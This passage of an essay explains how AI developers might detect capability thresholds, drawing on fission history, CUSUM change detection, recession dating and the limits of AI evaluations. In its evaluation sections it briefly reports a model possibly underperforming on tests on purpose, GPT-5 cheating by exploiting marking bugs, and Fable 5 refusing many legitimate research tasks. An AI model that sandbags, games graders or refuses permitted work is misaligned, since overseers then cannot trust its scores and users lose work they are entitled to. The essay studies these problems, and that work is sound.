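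Hahn wrote to Meitner, who worked out an explanation over Christmas with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch. They pictured a heavy nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, but the protons in a nucleus repel one another and weaken that tension. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch (1939) estimated that the surface tension disappears at about element 100. Uranium is element 92, close enough for one extra neutron to make the drop wobble and break in two. The whole nucleus changes shape, so no fragment has to get through Gamow's barrier. They calculated that the repulsion between the two halves would release about 200 million electron volts. The difference in mass between uranium and the lighter elements gave roughly the same amount.

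In mid-January Frisch tested the prediction. *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (Frisch, 1939) reports about 15 large pulses a minute from an ionisation chamber lined with uranium. Frisch saw none during several hours of checks with either the uranium or the neutron source removed. The number of pulses rose in proportion to the strength of the source, so they were not small pulses that happened to coincide. Pearson notes that the experiment would have been no harder in 1935. *Nuclear fission* (2026) reports that laboratories across Europe and North America confirmed fission within weeks. Most of the detection delay therefore disappeared once physicists knew what to look for.

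### The Chicago pile

By the spring of 1939 physicists had found that each split nucleus releases more than one neutron on average. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction keeps itself going. This depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If *k* is 0.9, then 100 neutrons become 90, then 81, and after 50 generations the chain has almost certainly died out. If *k* is exactly 1, the number stays steady. If *k* is 1.1, the 100 neutrons become nearly 12,000 after 50 generations. The threshold at *k* = 1 doesn't depend on how anyone defines it, because the behaviour of the system changes there.

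In late 1942 Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built a pile of graphite blocks and uranium, one layer at a time. The graphite slowed the neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, rose with each layer.

The team could follow this rise well before the pile was dangerous. Uranium releases a few neutrons by itself, and the pile multiplied them. For each neutron at the start, the total over all later generations is

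1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1.

At *k* = 0.5 this comes to 2 neutrons, at 0.9 to 10, and at 0.99 to 100. The count rises so steeply near the threshold that it is hard to extrapolate by eye. The inverse of the count is easier to use. It is proportional to 1 − *k*, falling from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.01 in the same three cases and reaching zero exactly when *k* reaches 1. Someone who plots the inverse against the number of layers can extend the line to zero and read off the layer at which the reaction will sustain itself. Fermi's version also allowed for the pile's growing size, and it gave about the 56th layer.

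On the night of 1 December the team finished the 57th layer. They measured the neutrons with one cadmium rod still in the pile to absorb them, and the count showed that removing the rod would start the reaction. Herbert Anderson, who was in charge that night, locked the rod in place until the morning.

On 2 December George Weil drew out the last rod a little at a time. After each step the count rose and then levelled off, as it should when *k* is below 1, and Fermi used a slide rule to predict the next level. In the afternoon he asked Weil to pull the rod out another foot and announced that this time the count would keep climbing, and it did. Hahn later described this as the day that proved a chain reaction was possible.

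Williamson's margin for error applied in Chicago too. Just below the threshold, the count takes so long to level off that an observer can't tell the pile from one just above it. Fermi didn't need to identify the exact moment of crossing. He had Weil move the rod far enough to make the count climb unmistakably, while *k* was still so close to 1 that the rise was slow and the team could stop the reaction.

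From the theory, the team knew what to measure, which value mattered, and what the instruments would show on either side of the threshold. They tested the theory with every layer they added and every movement of the rod, before they had to rely on it. If the counts had not followed the predicted line, Fermi would have known before the pile crossed the threshold that he did not understand it.

### How often does recognition come late?

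Fission and the Chicago pile show that recognition can fail badly or succeed almost perfectly, but not how often each happens. A study of scientific papers comes closer to giving a base rate.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for papers that other scientists ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite. They used 22,379,244 papers from more than a century of natural and social science, and a separate set of 384,649 physics papers. Earlier studies had set arbitrary minimums for the length of the sleep and the size of the awakening. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score, which they called the beauty coefficient:

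*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from publication to the year of most citations.

Here cₜ is the number of citations a paper received in year *t*, and ℓₜ is the number it would have received if its citations had risen in a straight line from publication to the peak. A paper with a straight rise scores 0, and one that becomes popular early can score below 0. A paper that goes uncited for ten years and then peaks at 20 citations in a year scores 90. If it goes uncited for twenty years before the same peak, it scores 190.

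Ke and colleagues found that the scores form a continuous range, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so they conclude that the phenomenon is "not exceptional". High scores are still rare. Only 1% of papers score about 33 or higher, although that is more than 200,000 of the 22 million papers. The paper with ten silent years in the example above would easily be among them. Chance alone doesn't explain the high scores. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, while one real physics paper scored 1,722.

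Some papers went decades before they were widely cited. Citations of a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, on a technique now used to simplify data with many variables, rose sharply only in 2002. Citations of a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, on a puzzle in quantum mechanics, did so only in 1994. Among the thousand papers with the highest scores for delayed recognition, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other fields, so people outside a field often found a use for the work.

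How late scientists begin to cite a piece of work also barely predicts how late inventors do. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated separate delay scores for citations of the same work in scientific papers and in patents, and the correlation between them was only 0.09. Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that when almost nobody cites a paper at first, its chance of attracting many citations later falls rapidly the longer it goes unnoticed.

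These figures are only loosely related to how well scientists recognised thresholds. Citations measure use, and a paper may become useful only when something else changes. Citations of a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide rose sharply in 2007, once many researchers had begun to work on graphene, a related material. Graphene research did not exist in 1958, so chemists then had not overlooked it. The study would also miss the delay in discovering fission, because the lost years lay between the first experiments and Hahn and Strassmann's paper, to which physicists reacted at once.

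### The cases that nobody remembers

Historians remember Noddack's suggestion because it was right. Many other suggestions must have contradicted accepted physics in the 1930s, and scientists forgot most of the wrong ones. Suppose that 2 of 100 such suggestions were correct and that physicists ignored them all. They would have judged 98 correctly, but a history of important discoveries would include only the two mistakes, and its readers would think physicists were very bad at judging new ideas. Nobody knows the true figures, so the story of fission can't be used to decide how seriously to take an unpopular claim about AI.

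The study of citations has a similar problem, because it left out nearly 12.8 million papers that nobody had cited by the end of the period. Most are probably not important, but some may be important work that nobody has recognised yet, and no measure based on awakening can identify which. People also forget false alarms unless they were spectacular, like the claims of cold fusion in 1989 and of the room-temperature superconductor LK-99 in 2023.

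Even the Chicago pile is a selected case. People celebrate it because the prediction came true, and they rarely commemorate confident predictions that fail. But the team's method doesn't depend on this selection in the same way, because they made a series of predictions, layer after layer, and would have seen any of them fail.

### How far AI meets the conditions

The Chicago team knew beforehand what they were looking for, as developers with written thresholds do now. But when nobody has named an ability, developers, like the Rome group, don't know to look for it.

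The team also had a quantity to measure and knew from theory which value mattered. AI has many measurable quantities, such as METR's time horizon. A developer can plot and extend it much like the inverse neutron count and predict roughly when it will reach 20 hours, but no theory implies that anything changes at 20 hours. The closest thing to *k* would be a measure of whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large. Nobody knows how to measure that the way Fermi counted neutrons. The threshold in Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the pace of progress, is different, because a company could double its pace and then slow down again as new ideas became harder to find.

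AI developers can partly follow the Chicago team's method of taking small steps. The team measured the pile after each layer, and a developer can test a model at intervals during training. But new tools and ways of prompting can still raise a model's abilities after training. Fermi could also stop the reaction with a control rod, whereas a company can't take back a model's weights after releasing them for anyone to download.

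Some AI tests, like the experiment with the aluminium foil, can't detect the result that matters. Todd's estimate for Mythos lay beyond the longest task in the test, so the test could not measure the increase he was looking for. Developers can guard against this by trying their tests on something that should produce a positive result, as Hahn and Strassmann did with genuine radium. For example, they could give a test of dangerous biological skill to human experts. If the experts score no better than novices, a low score from a model is not reassuring.

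Frisch's condition is the hardest to meet. When he removed the uranium, the pulses stopped. To show in the same way that AI has doubled the pace of research, a company would have to repeat a year of its work without AI. It can withhold AI from randomly chosen tasks and compare how long they take with the time taken on tasks where AI is allowed, but that measures the effect on individual tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress.

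## How quickly can faster progress be told apart from noise?

A change in the pace of progress is visible only over several models, and luck affects every model's score. Waiting for more models makes a real change easier to tell from a fluke, but it also delays detection. Statisticians have worked on this problem for about a century, at first for factories, where a manager wants to learn quickly that a machine has gone wrong but can't stop the line for every odd part. Their results show roughly how long the wait has to be.

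### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule that people still use, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. As Xie, Zou and colleagues explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), it works like this:

1. For each new observation, calculate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the change has happened than if it hasn't. Take the logarithm, so that evidence for a change gets a positive score and evidence against it a negative one.
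2. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a height chosen in advance.

Without the reset, ten years of normal progress would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a change would have to cancel all of it before anyone noticed.

Here is an illustrative example. A capability index rises 14 points a year, and someone wants to know as soon as possible if the pace doubles to 28. A new model comes out every two months, so the average step from one model to the next is 14/6 = 2.33 points before the change and 4.67 after it. Suppose that the steps vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that each step's luck is independent of the others. The score for a step of *x* points is then

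(4.67 − 2.33)/3² × (*x* − 3.5) ≈ 0.26 × (*x* − 3.5).

The 3.5 is halfway between the two averages, so any larger step counts as evidence for the doubling. Six models might go as follows:

| Step (points) | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.39 | 0 (reset) |
| 6 | +0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | +0.13 | 0.78 |
| 1 | −0.65 | 0.13 |
| 7 | +0.91 | 1.04 |
| 5 | +0.39 | 1.43 |

The step of 7 is only about 2.5 times as probable at the doubled pace as at the old one, even though it looks impressive. If the alarm height is 4.09, the natural logarithm of 60, the alarm sounds when the steps since the last reset are 60 times as probable at the doubled pace. After these six models, they are about four times as probable.

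### The price of fewer false alarms

A lower alarm height catches a change sooner but produces more false alarms. Xie and colleagues show this with simulated data whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation, a change too small to see in a chart of the raw data. With an alarm height of 2, CUSUM caught the shift 60 observations after it happened. With a height of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

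In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden worked out the best possible trade-off. He measured false alarms by the average time between them when nothing changes. For the delay he took the average in the worst case because, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of his work, explains, no single rule has the shortest delay for every possible date of change. He showed that when false alarms are rare, no rule can do better than

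expected delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per observation,

and that Page's rule comes this close. The information is the average score that each observation adds once the change has happened. For bell-curve noise it equals the square of the change in the average step, divided by twice the square of the noise.

In the example, the information per model is 2.33²/(2 × 3²) = 0.30. If one false alarm is allowed per 60 models, or one in ten years, the expected delay is 4.09/0.30, which is between 13 and 14 models, or more than two years. If better measurement halves the noise to 1.5 points, the information quadruples and the delay falls to 3 or 4 models, about seven months.

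| | Noise of 3 points | Noise of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Information per model | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| Delay by Lorden's formula | 13–14 models | 3–4 models |
| Delay if false alarms come exactly once per 60 models | about 7 models | about 3 models |
| Best chance of catching the doubling with the first faster model | 9% | 28% |

The formula's delays are first-order approximations, accurate only when false alarms are very rare. In the noisier case, an alarm height of 4.09 would produce fewer than one false alarm per 400 models. A finer approximation by the statistician David Siegmund shows that a height of about 2.2 is enough to limit false alarms to one per 60 models, which cuts the delay to about 7 models, or 14 months.

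The last row of the table comes from an older rule, the Shewhart chart, which judges each observation alone. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, no other rule has a better chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. With noise of 3 points that chance is 9%, so any rule with the same false-alarm rate would usually miss the doubling when the first faster model appeared.

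Because the formula uses a logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 7 or 8 models to the delay in the noisier case. But if the pace rises by only half as much, to 21 points a year, the formula's delay quadruples to about 54 models, or nine years.

### What breaks the assumptions

The example assumes that the observer knows both the old pace and the new one. If the observer designs the rule for a doubling and the pace rises to 21 points a year, the average step is 3.5 points and the average score is zero. The total then moves up and down at random, and the alarm sounds only when the total gets high enough by chance.

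Real scores are often not independent either. Two models that share training data may both do unusually well on the same benchmark, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied CUSUM to a measure of how far one general factor explains models' scores on four benchmarks, and found a change in early 2024 with a *p*-value of 0.004. But each value was calculated from the same data as the previous one plus one more model, so successive values were not independent. The paper acknowledges this, and also that its significance test can fail to distinguish a gradual trend from a sudden break.

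The most common mistake is to choose the date of the break after looking at the data. Suppose an analyst tests 20 possible dates, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one break by luck would be 64%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but still far above 5%. The same problem arises when someone spots a bend in a chart and tests only that date, as if they had named it beforehand. CUSUM's starting point also depends on the data, since each reset begins a new count, but its false-alarm rate already allows for this.

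Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, show how to search properly for a break in a trend. They measured how well models design machine-learning experiments by comparing the computing time a model and a human expert need to reach the same result. For every release date with at least three models on each side, they compared the fit of two trend lines with the fit of one. The biggest improvement came at the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. They then repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series that had no break, and fewer than one in a thousand showed an improvement that large.

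A break on this measure is therefore very hard to attribute to chance, but its date is much less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their data, the break fell on the same day only 48% of the time, and 20% of the time it fell at the release of GPT-5.4. They estimate that models' efficiency doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months (range 1.7 to 5) after it. Another score from the same runs, which measured the quality of the final result, showed no significant break. The paper came out in October 2026, ten months after the break.

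### How economists date recessions

Economists face the same choice between speed and false alarms when they decide whether a recession has begun. In the United States the official dates come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* describes the committee's approach as "retrospective". The committee waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions, and announces that an expansion has ended only when it is confident of a recession. The list in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* shows how long this has taken since 1980:

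| Expansion ended | Committee announced it | Delay | Recession ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 months | July 1980 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 months | November 1982 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 months | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months | April 2020 |

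The committee twice announced that a recession had started when it was already over, in 1991 and 2020. The delay was shortest in 2020, when the change was sharpest, which is consistent with Lorden's formula. The pandemic had closed much of the economy, so a few months of data held more information than the data from most of 2008.

The economist Claudia Sahm devised a much faster rule. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. Anyone can check it on the day the government publishes the figures. The jobs report of August 2, 2024, which put unemployment at 4.3%, triggered the rule (Congressional Research Service, *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, 2024).

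Despite the signal, Sahm herself told Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, that she was not concerned that the country was in a recession at that moment. A few days earlier, Fortune (2024) had reported her reasoning that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic had changed the supply of workers. Unemployment can rise because employers cut jobs or because more people start looking for work, and her rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

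She appears to have been right. The committee has dated no peak since February 2020, and EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) puts the rule's latest reading at 0.00. A capability index has the same weakness as the unemployment rate, because CUSUM would raise the same alarm whether AI or extra chips had caused the faster progress.

### Delay from missing tests

Noise is not the only source of delay, because a developer may have no test that could show the crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a model of this problem. They place dangerous capabilities on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assume that a system's true level rises by one unit in each period. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any of its tests has detected. If the tests have a detection rate of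 *k* per unit, the chance that they have still missed the crossing when the system is *d* units past the threshold is

e^(−*kd*).

Bova and colleagues compare thorough tests with weaker ones, and their results correspond to detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per period, respectively. The thorough tests detect the crossing after 0.5 periods on average. The weaker tests take 1.5 periods on average when they detect it, and there is an 8% chance that the system reaches the top of the scale before they do.

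The results get much worse if the developer has few tests for levels above 6, perhaps because it lacked the resources to design them. With a detection rate of only 0.1 there, the weaker set of tests misses the crossing altogether 40% of the time. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, the chance of a miss rises above 80%, however good the tests are lower down. To notice a crossing, a developer therefore needs good tests just above the threshold as well as below it.

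The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never give false positives, so it can't show the downside of greater sensitivity. It does show that an average delay can mislead, because the average leaves out the crossings that nobody found. When tests become scarcer above 6, the weaker set's average delay falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27, even though it misses far more crossings. Bova and colleagues also warn that competition leaves less time to build tests, and that people under pressure may dismiss an early warning as a false positive, so that nobody acts despite the short detection delay.

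### Searching the public record

The speed-up of 2024 took a long time to establish. METR first suggested it from six data points, as *METR Time Horizons* recounts, and had firmer evidence only with its 2026 update. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* The paper fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures, and the best description was a separate, steeper line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

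Several other curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the new rate precisely. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly concern mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

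Even the direction of a change can be disputed. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted flattening curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a plateau in the near future. Its model assumes that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough as important as reasoning, so the prediction comes partly from the choice of curve. No plateau had appeared on Epoch AI's index by November, when *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend.

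People who accept more false alarms can detect an acceleration sooner. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of AI progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. Their example has 60 models a year, ten times as many as the index in the earlier example. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. They recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation.

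On real data, Ho and colleagues found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. Their rule required a factor of 2, so it would have missed an acceleration that later work supports.

When Mythos appeared to make six months of progress in two, Todd proposed waiting to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. How much evidence those releases would provide depends on the noise. In the illustrative example with noise of 3 points, two more models at the doubled pace would typically be only 1.8 times as probable if the pace had doubled as if the old trend had continued. With noise of 1.5 points, they would be 11 times as probable.

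Todd also looked at revenue, which is harder to game than a benchmark. The combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth could have accelerated as Anthropic's share of the total rose, even if neither company sped up. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

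In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for signs of acceleration outside AI companies, using public discoveries up to August. They used January 2026 as the possible break in every series, which avoids choosing the date that makes acceleration look greatest in each one. The clearest change was in software security. People reported 6 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026, an increase large enough to recognise without elaborate statistics.

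It is harder to say what had accelerated, because companies were spending heavily on searching for vulnerabilities and the number of reports partly reflects that effort. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported vulnerabilities grew by 45%, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. However, exploitation can come months or years later.

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven series on the efficiency of algorithms. Some of these null results are stronger evidence than others. Every development version of the chess program Stockfish plays 20,000 games against the same opponent, so the noise is low and a doubled pace would soon have shown. Gurobi, which makes software for optimisation problems, publishes its speed gains once a year, so its series could not yet show a change in 2026.

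In August METR saw no sign that progress on multiplying large matrices was accelerating, but that result was out of date by October. Mathematicians measure the difficulty of the problem by an exponent, and all the improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to 2.371. In October OpenAI published a faster method that lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large, and in November it ended the series by proving that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Nobody could have extrapolated the October drop from the earlier improvements.

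A sparse series can still be informative if the change is big enough. METR judged the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions, too sparse to use because people had solved only one since 2000. AI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). At the old rate, the chance of two or more solutions in a given three months was about 1 in 20,000. About a hundred such periods have passed since 2000, so the chance of this happening in at least one of them was roughly 1 in 200.

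### Models that outsiders can't test

All these searches use public data, and METR stresses that AI companies may be making discoveries they don't disclose. METR could estimate the pace of progress inside Anthropic only because the company gave it confidential data. Even released models can be hard to measure. According to METR, Anthropic restricted how much Fable 5 would help with developing frontier AI, the ability that matters most for an acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn left Fable 5.0 out of their study because it refused so many of their tasks.

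If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, outsiders observe it six months later. In the noisier version of the example, with false alarms once per 60 models, this would raise the delay from 14 months to 20. Holding models back can also distort the apparent pace. Todd points out that if the full release of Mythos took another month, its six months of progress would have taken three months instead of two.

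The distortion is worst if companies hold back each new model for longer than the last, perhaps because stronger models need more safety work. Suppose progress inside a company has doubled to 28 points a year, with a new model every two months, but each model waits a month longer for release than the one before. The public then sees a new model every three months, and the index appears to rise by about 19 points a year. That is only about a third faster than before the doubling, and an increase that small would take far longer to tell apart from noise.

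## How can tests miss a threshold, or show one that is not there?

Waiting for more models averages out random error, but it doesn't correct a test that errs in the same direction every time. A developer will keep missing threshold crossings if its tests always underestimate its models, and will keep raising false alarms if they overestimate them.

### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing power and tuning that a tester uses to bring out what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester got and the score better elicitation would have produced.

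The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI published GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020. Testers usually asked such models for an answer straight away, and the models did badly on arithmetic problems that take several steps. In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that large models do much better if the prompt contains worked examples, because the models then write out the steps before answering. That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding just the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems.

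Nobody had retrained the model between those two scores. If a policy had set a threshold at 50%, the model would have been well below or well above it depending on a single sentence in the prompt. OpenAI had tuned that version since 2020, so we can't infer from the figures how well the original GPT-3 would have done.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways besides prompting to improve a trained model: tools such as web browsers, scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps), picking the best of several answers, and generating better data for tuning. It compares them by estimating how much extra computing power in training would have improved the score by the same amount. Most methods matched more than a fivefold increase in computing power, and some matched more than a twentyfold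 increase. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples, so a fivefold gain equals nearly a year and a half of that growth. Tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people other than the developer can make these improvements after release.

It is hard to say how much elicitation is enough, because there is always some further way to raise a score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort, but leaves the right amount of effort as an open question.

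Tuning complicates testing because it can teach a model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations may give a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. If a model passes a test only after training on thousands of expert examples, it is debatable whether it had the ability before. This hardly matters for a misuse threshold, where the practical question is whether a bad actor has the means to do the same tuning.

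Even the number of attempts allowed can decide a test's result. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven developers had reported by mid-2025. On some hacking tests, Anthropic counted a task as solved if its model succeeded in any of 30 attempts, while OpenAI allowed 12. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would solve the task 46% of the time with 12 attempts and 79% of the time with 30. The higher figure is right for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one who gets a single chance.

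Both companies also tested versions without safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide an ability. Neither reported tuning a model for a dangerous task. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no tests of this kind. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model leaves out the elicitation, it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

The gap is smaller between two careful set-ups. When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old one. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 in the new system, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. On METR's larger set of tasks, the differences almost vanished. This is reassuring about METR's consistency, but it can't show how far both set-ups fell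 short of what someone might get from the same models next year.

### Abilities outside the test

Good elicitation doesn't help if the test covers the wrong thing. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR writes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

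Abilities are uneven even within software. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon is therefore a poor guide to performance on any particular task. If a threshold concerns one dangerous task that takes an expert ten hours, a model with a two-hour horizon might still do it every time.

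A model may also recognise a test and do worse on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. The method depends on the reasoning being readable and honest.

### Scores that are too good

The same review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating, which raises a score instead of lowering it. A model can exploit a mistake in the marking program and get full credit without doing the work. METR checks its runs for this with software and human reviewers, and corrects the scores.

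Another cause is contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Developers train on huge amounts of internet text, and many benchmarks come from the internet too. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that when a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. METR keeps many of its tasks private for this reason, and won't use a provider that stores its data. But the topics of the tasks are public, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

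Flaws in the tasks can distort a trend as well as a single score. For its January release, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Many of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty marking or easy ways to cheat. On the new set, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Both figures were based on mostly the same models, so the drop did not reflect faster AI progress. Someone who compared last year's published figure with this year's without noticing the change of tasks could easily have reported an acceleration.

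### Tidy tasks and messy work

A score can be accurate and still lead people to expect too much of a model. METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have clear criteria that a computer can check. Real work often has neither feature. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that they did much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it.

The human times also make the models look more capable than they are. Most of METR's times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, and an employee who knew the code would finish sooner. A model with a two-hour horizon can do what a new contractor does in two hours, which may take that employee half an hour.

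Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI is one small employer with unusual work, but it also built the index, so it had no obvious reason to play down what a high score means.

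*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies to estimate the length of task at which their models succeed 80% of the time. The estimates are an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The task lengths inferred from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

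These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam didn't have measured horizons for the benchmarks, so he inferred them from scores on Epoch AI's index. Employees also ask for things that no model could do, perhaps because the request is unclear or a file is missing. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam would then be comparing a horizon at 94% success on feasible requests with one at 80% success on benchmarks, and requiring a higher success rate always shortens the horizon. Still, only a very large correction would remove a factor of 33, and OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

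### Sudden jumps and how people score them

Some apparent thresholds come from arithmetic. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model succeeds at each independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing the task is then *p*¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Average number of failed steps in ten | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
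| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a rise from 80% to 95% in the success rate at each step raises the success rate on the whole task from about 11% to 60%. If one model is at 80% per step and the next is at 95%, with no models in between, the ability seems to have appeared suddenly.

This was central to a dispute about whether abilities emerge suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tasks, such as multi-step arithmetic, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then did far better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, developers could get very little warning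 of a threshold.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage produced by the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the jumps appeared with all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer matched exactly. With measures that gave partial credit, such as the probability a model assigned to each correct piece of text, the same models improved smoothly and predictably. Schaeffer and his colleagues also blamed small tests. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 90% of the time, so the test will usually miss its early progress.

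Later work accepted part of this reply. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, still show jumps with the smoother measures. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that the smoother measures can show progress where there is none. Take a test with four options per question. One model is always certain that the answer is A, while another always gives each option 25%. Neither has learned anything about the questions, and both get a quarter of them right. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. The first model scores 1.5 and the second 0.75.

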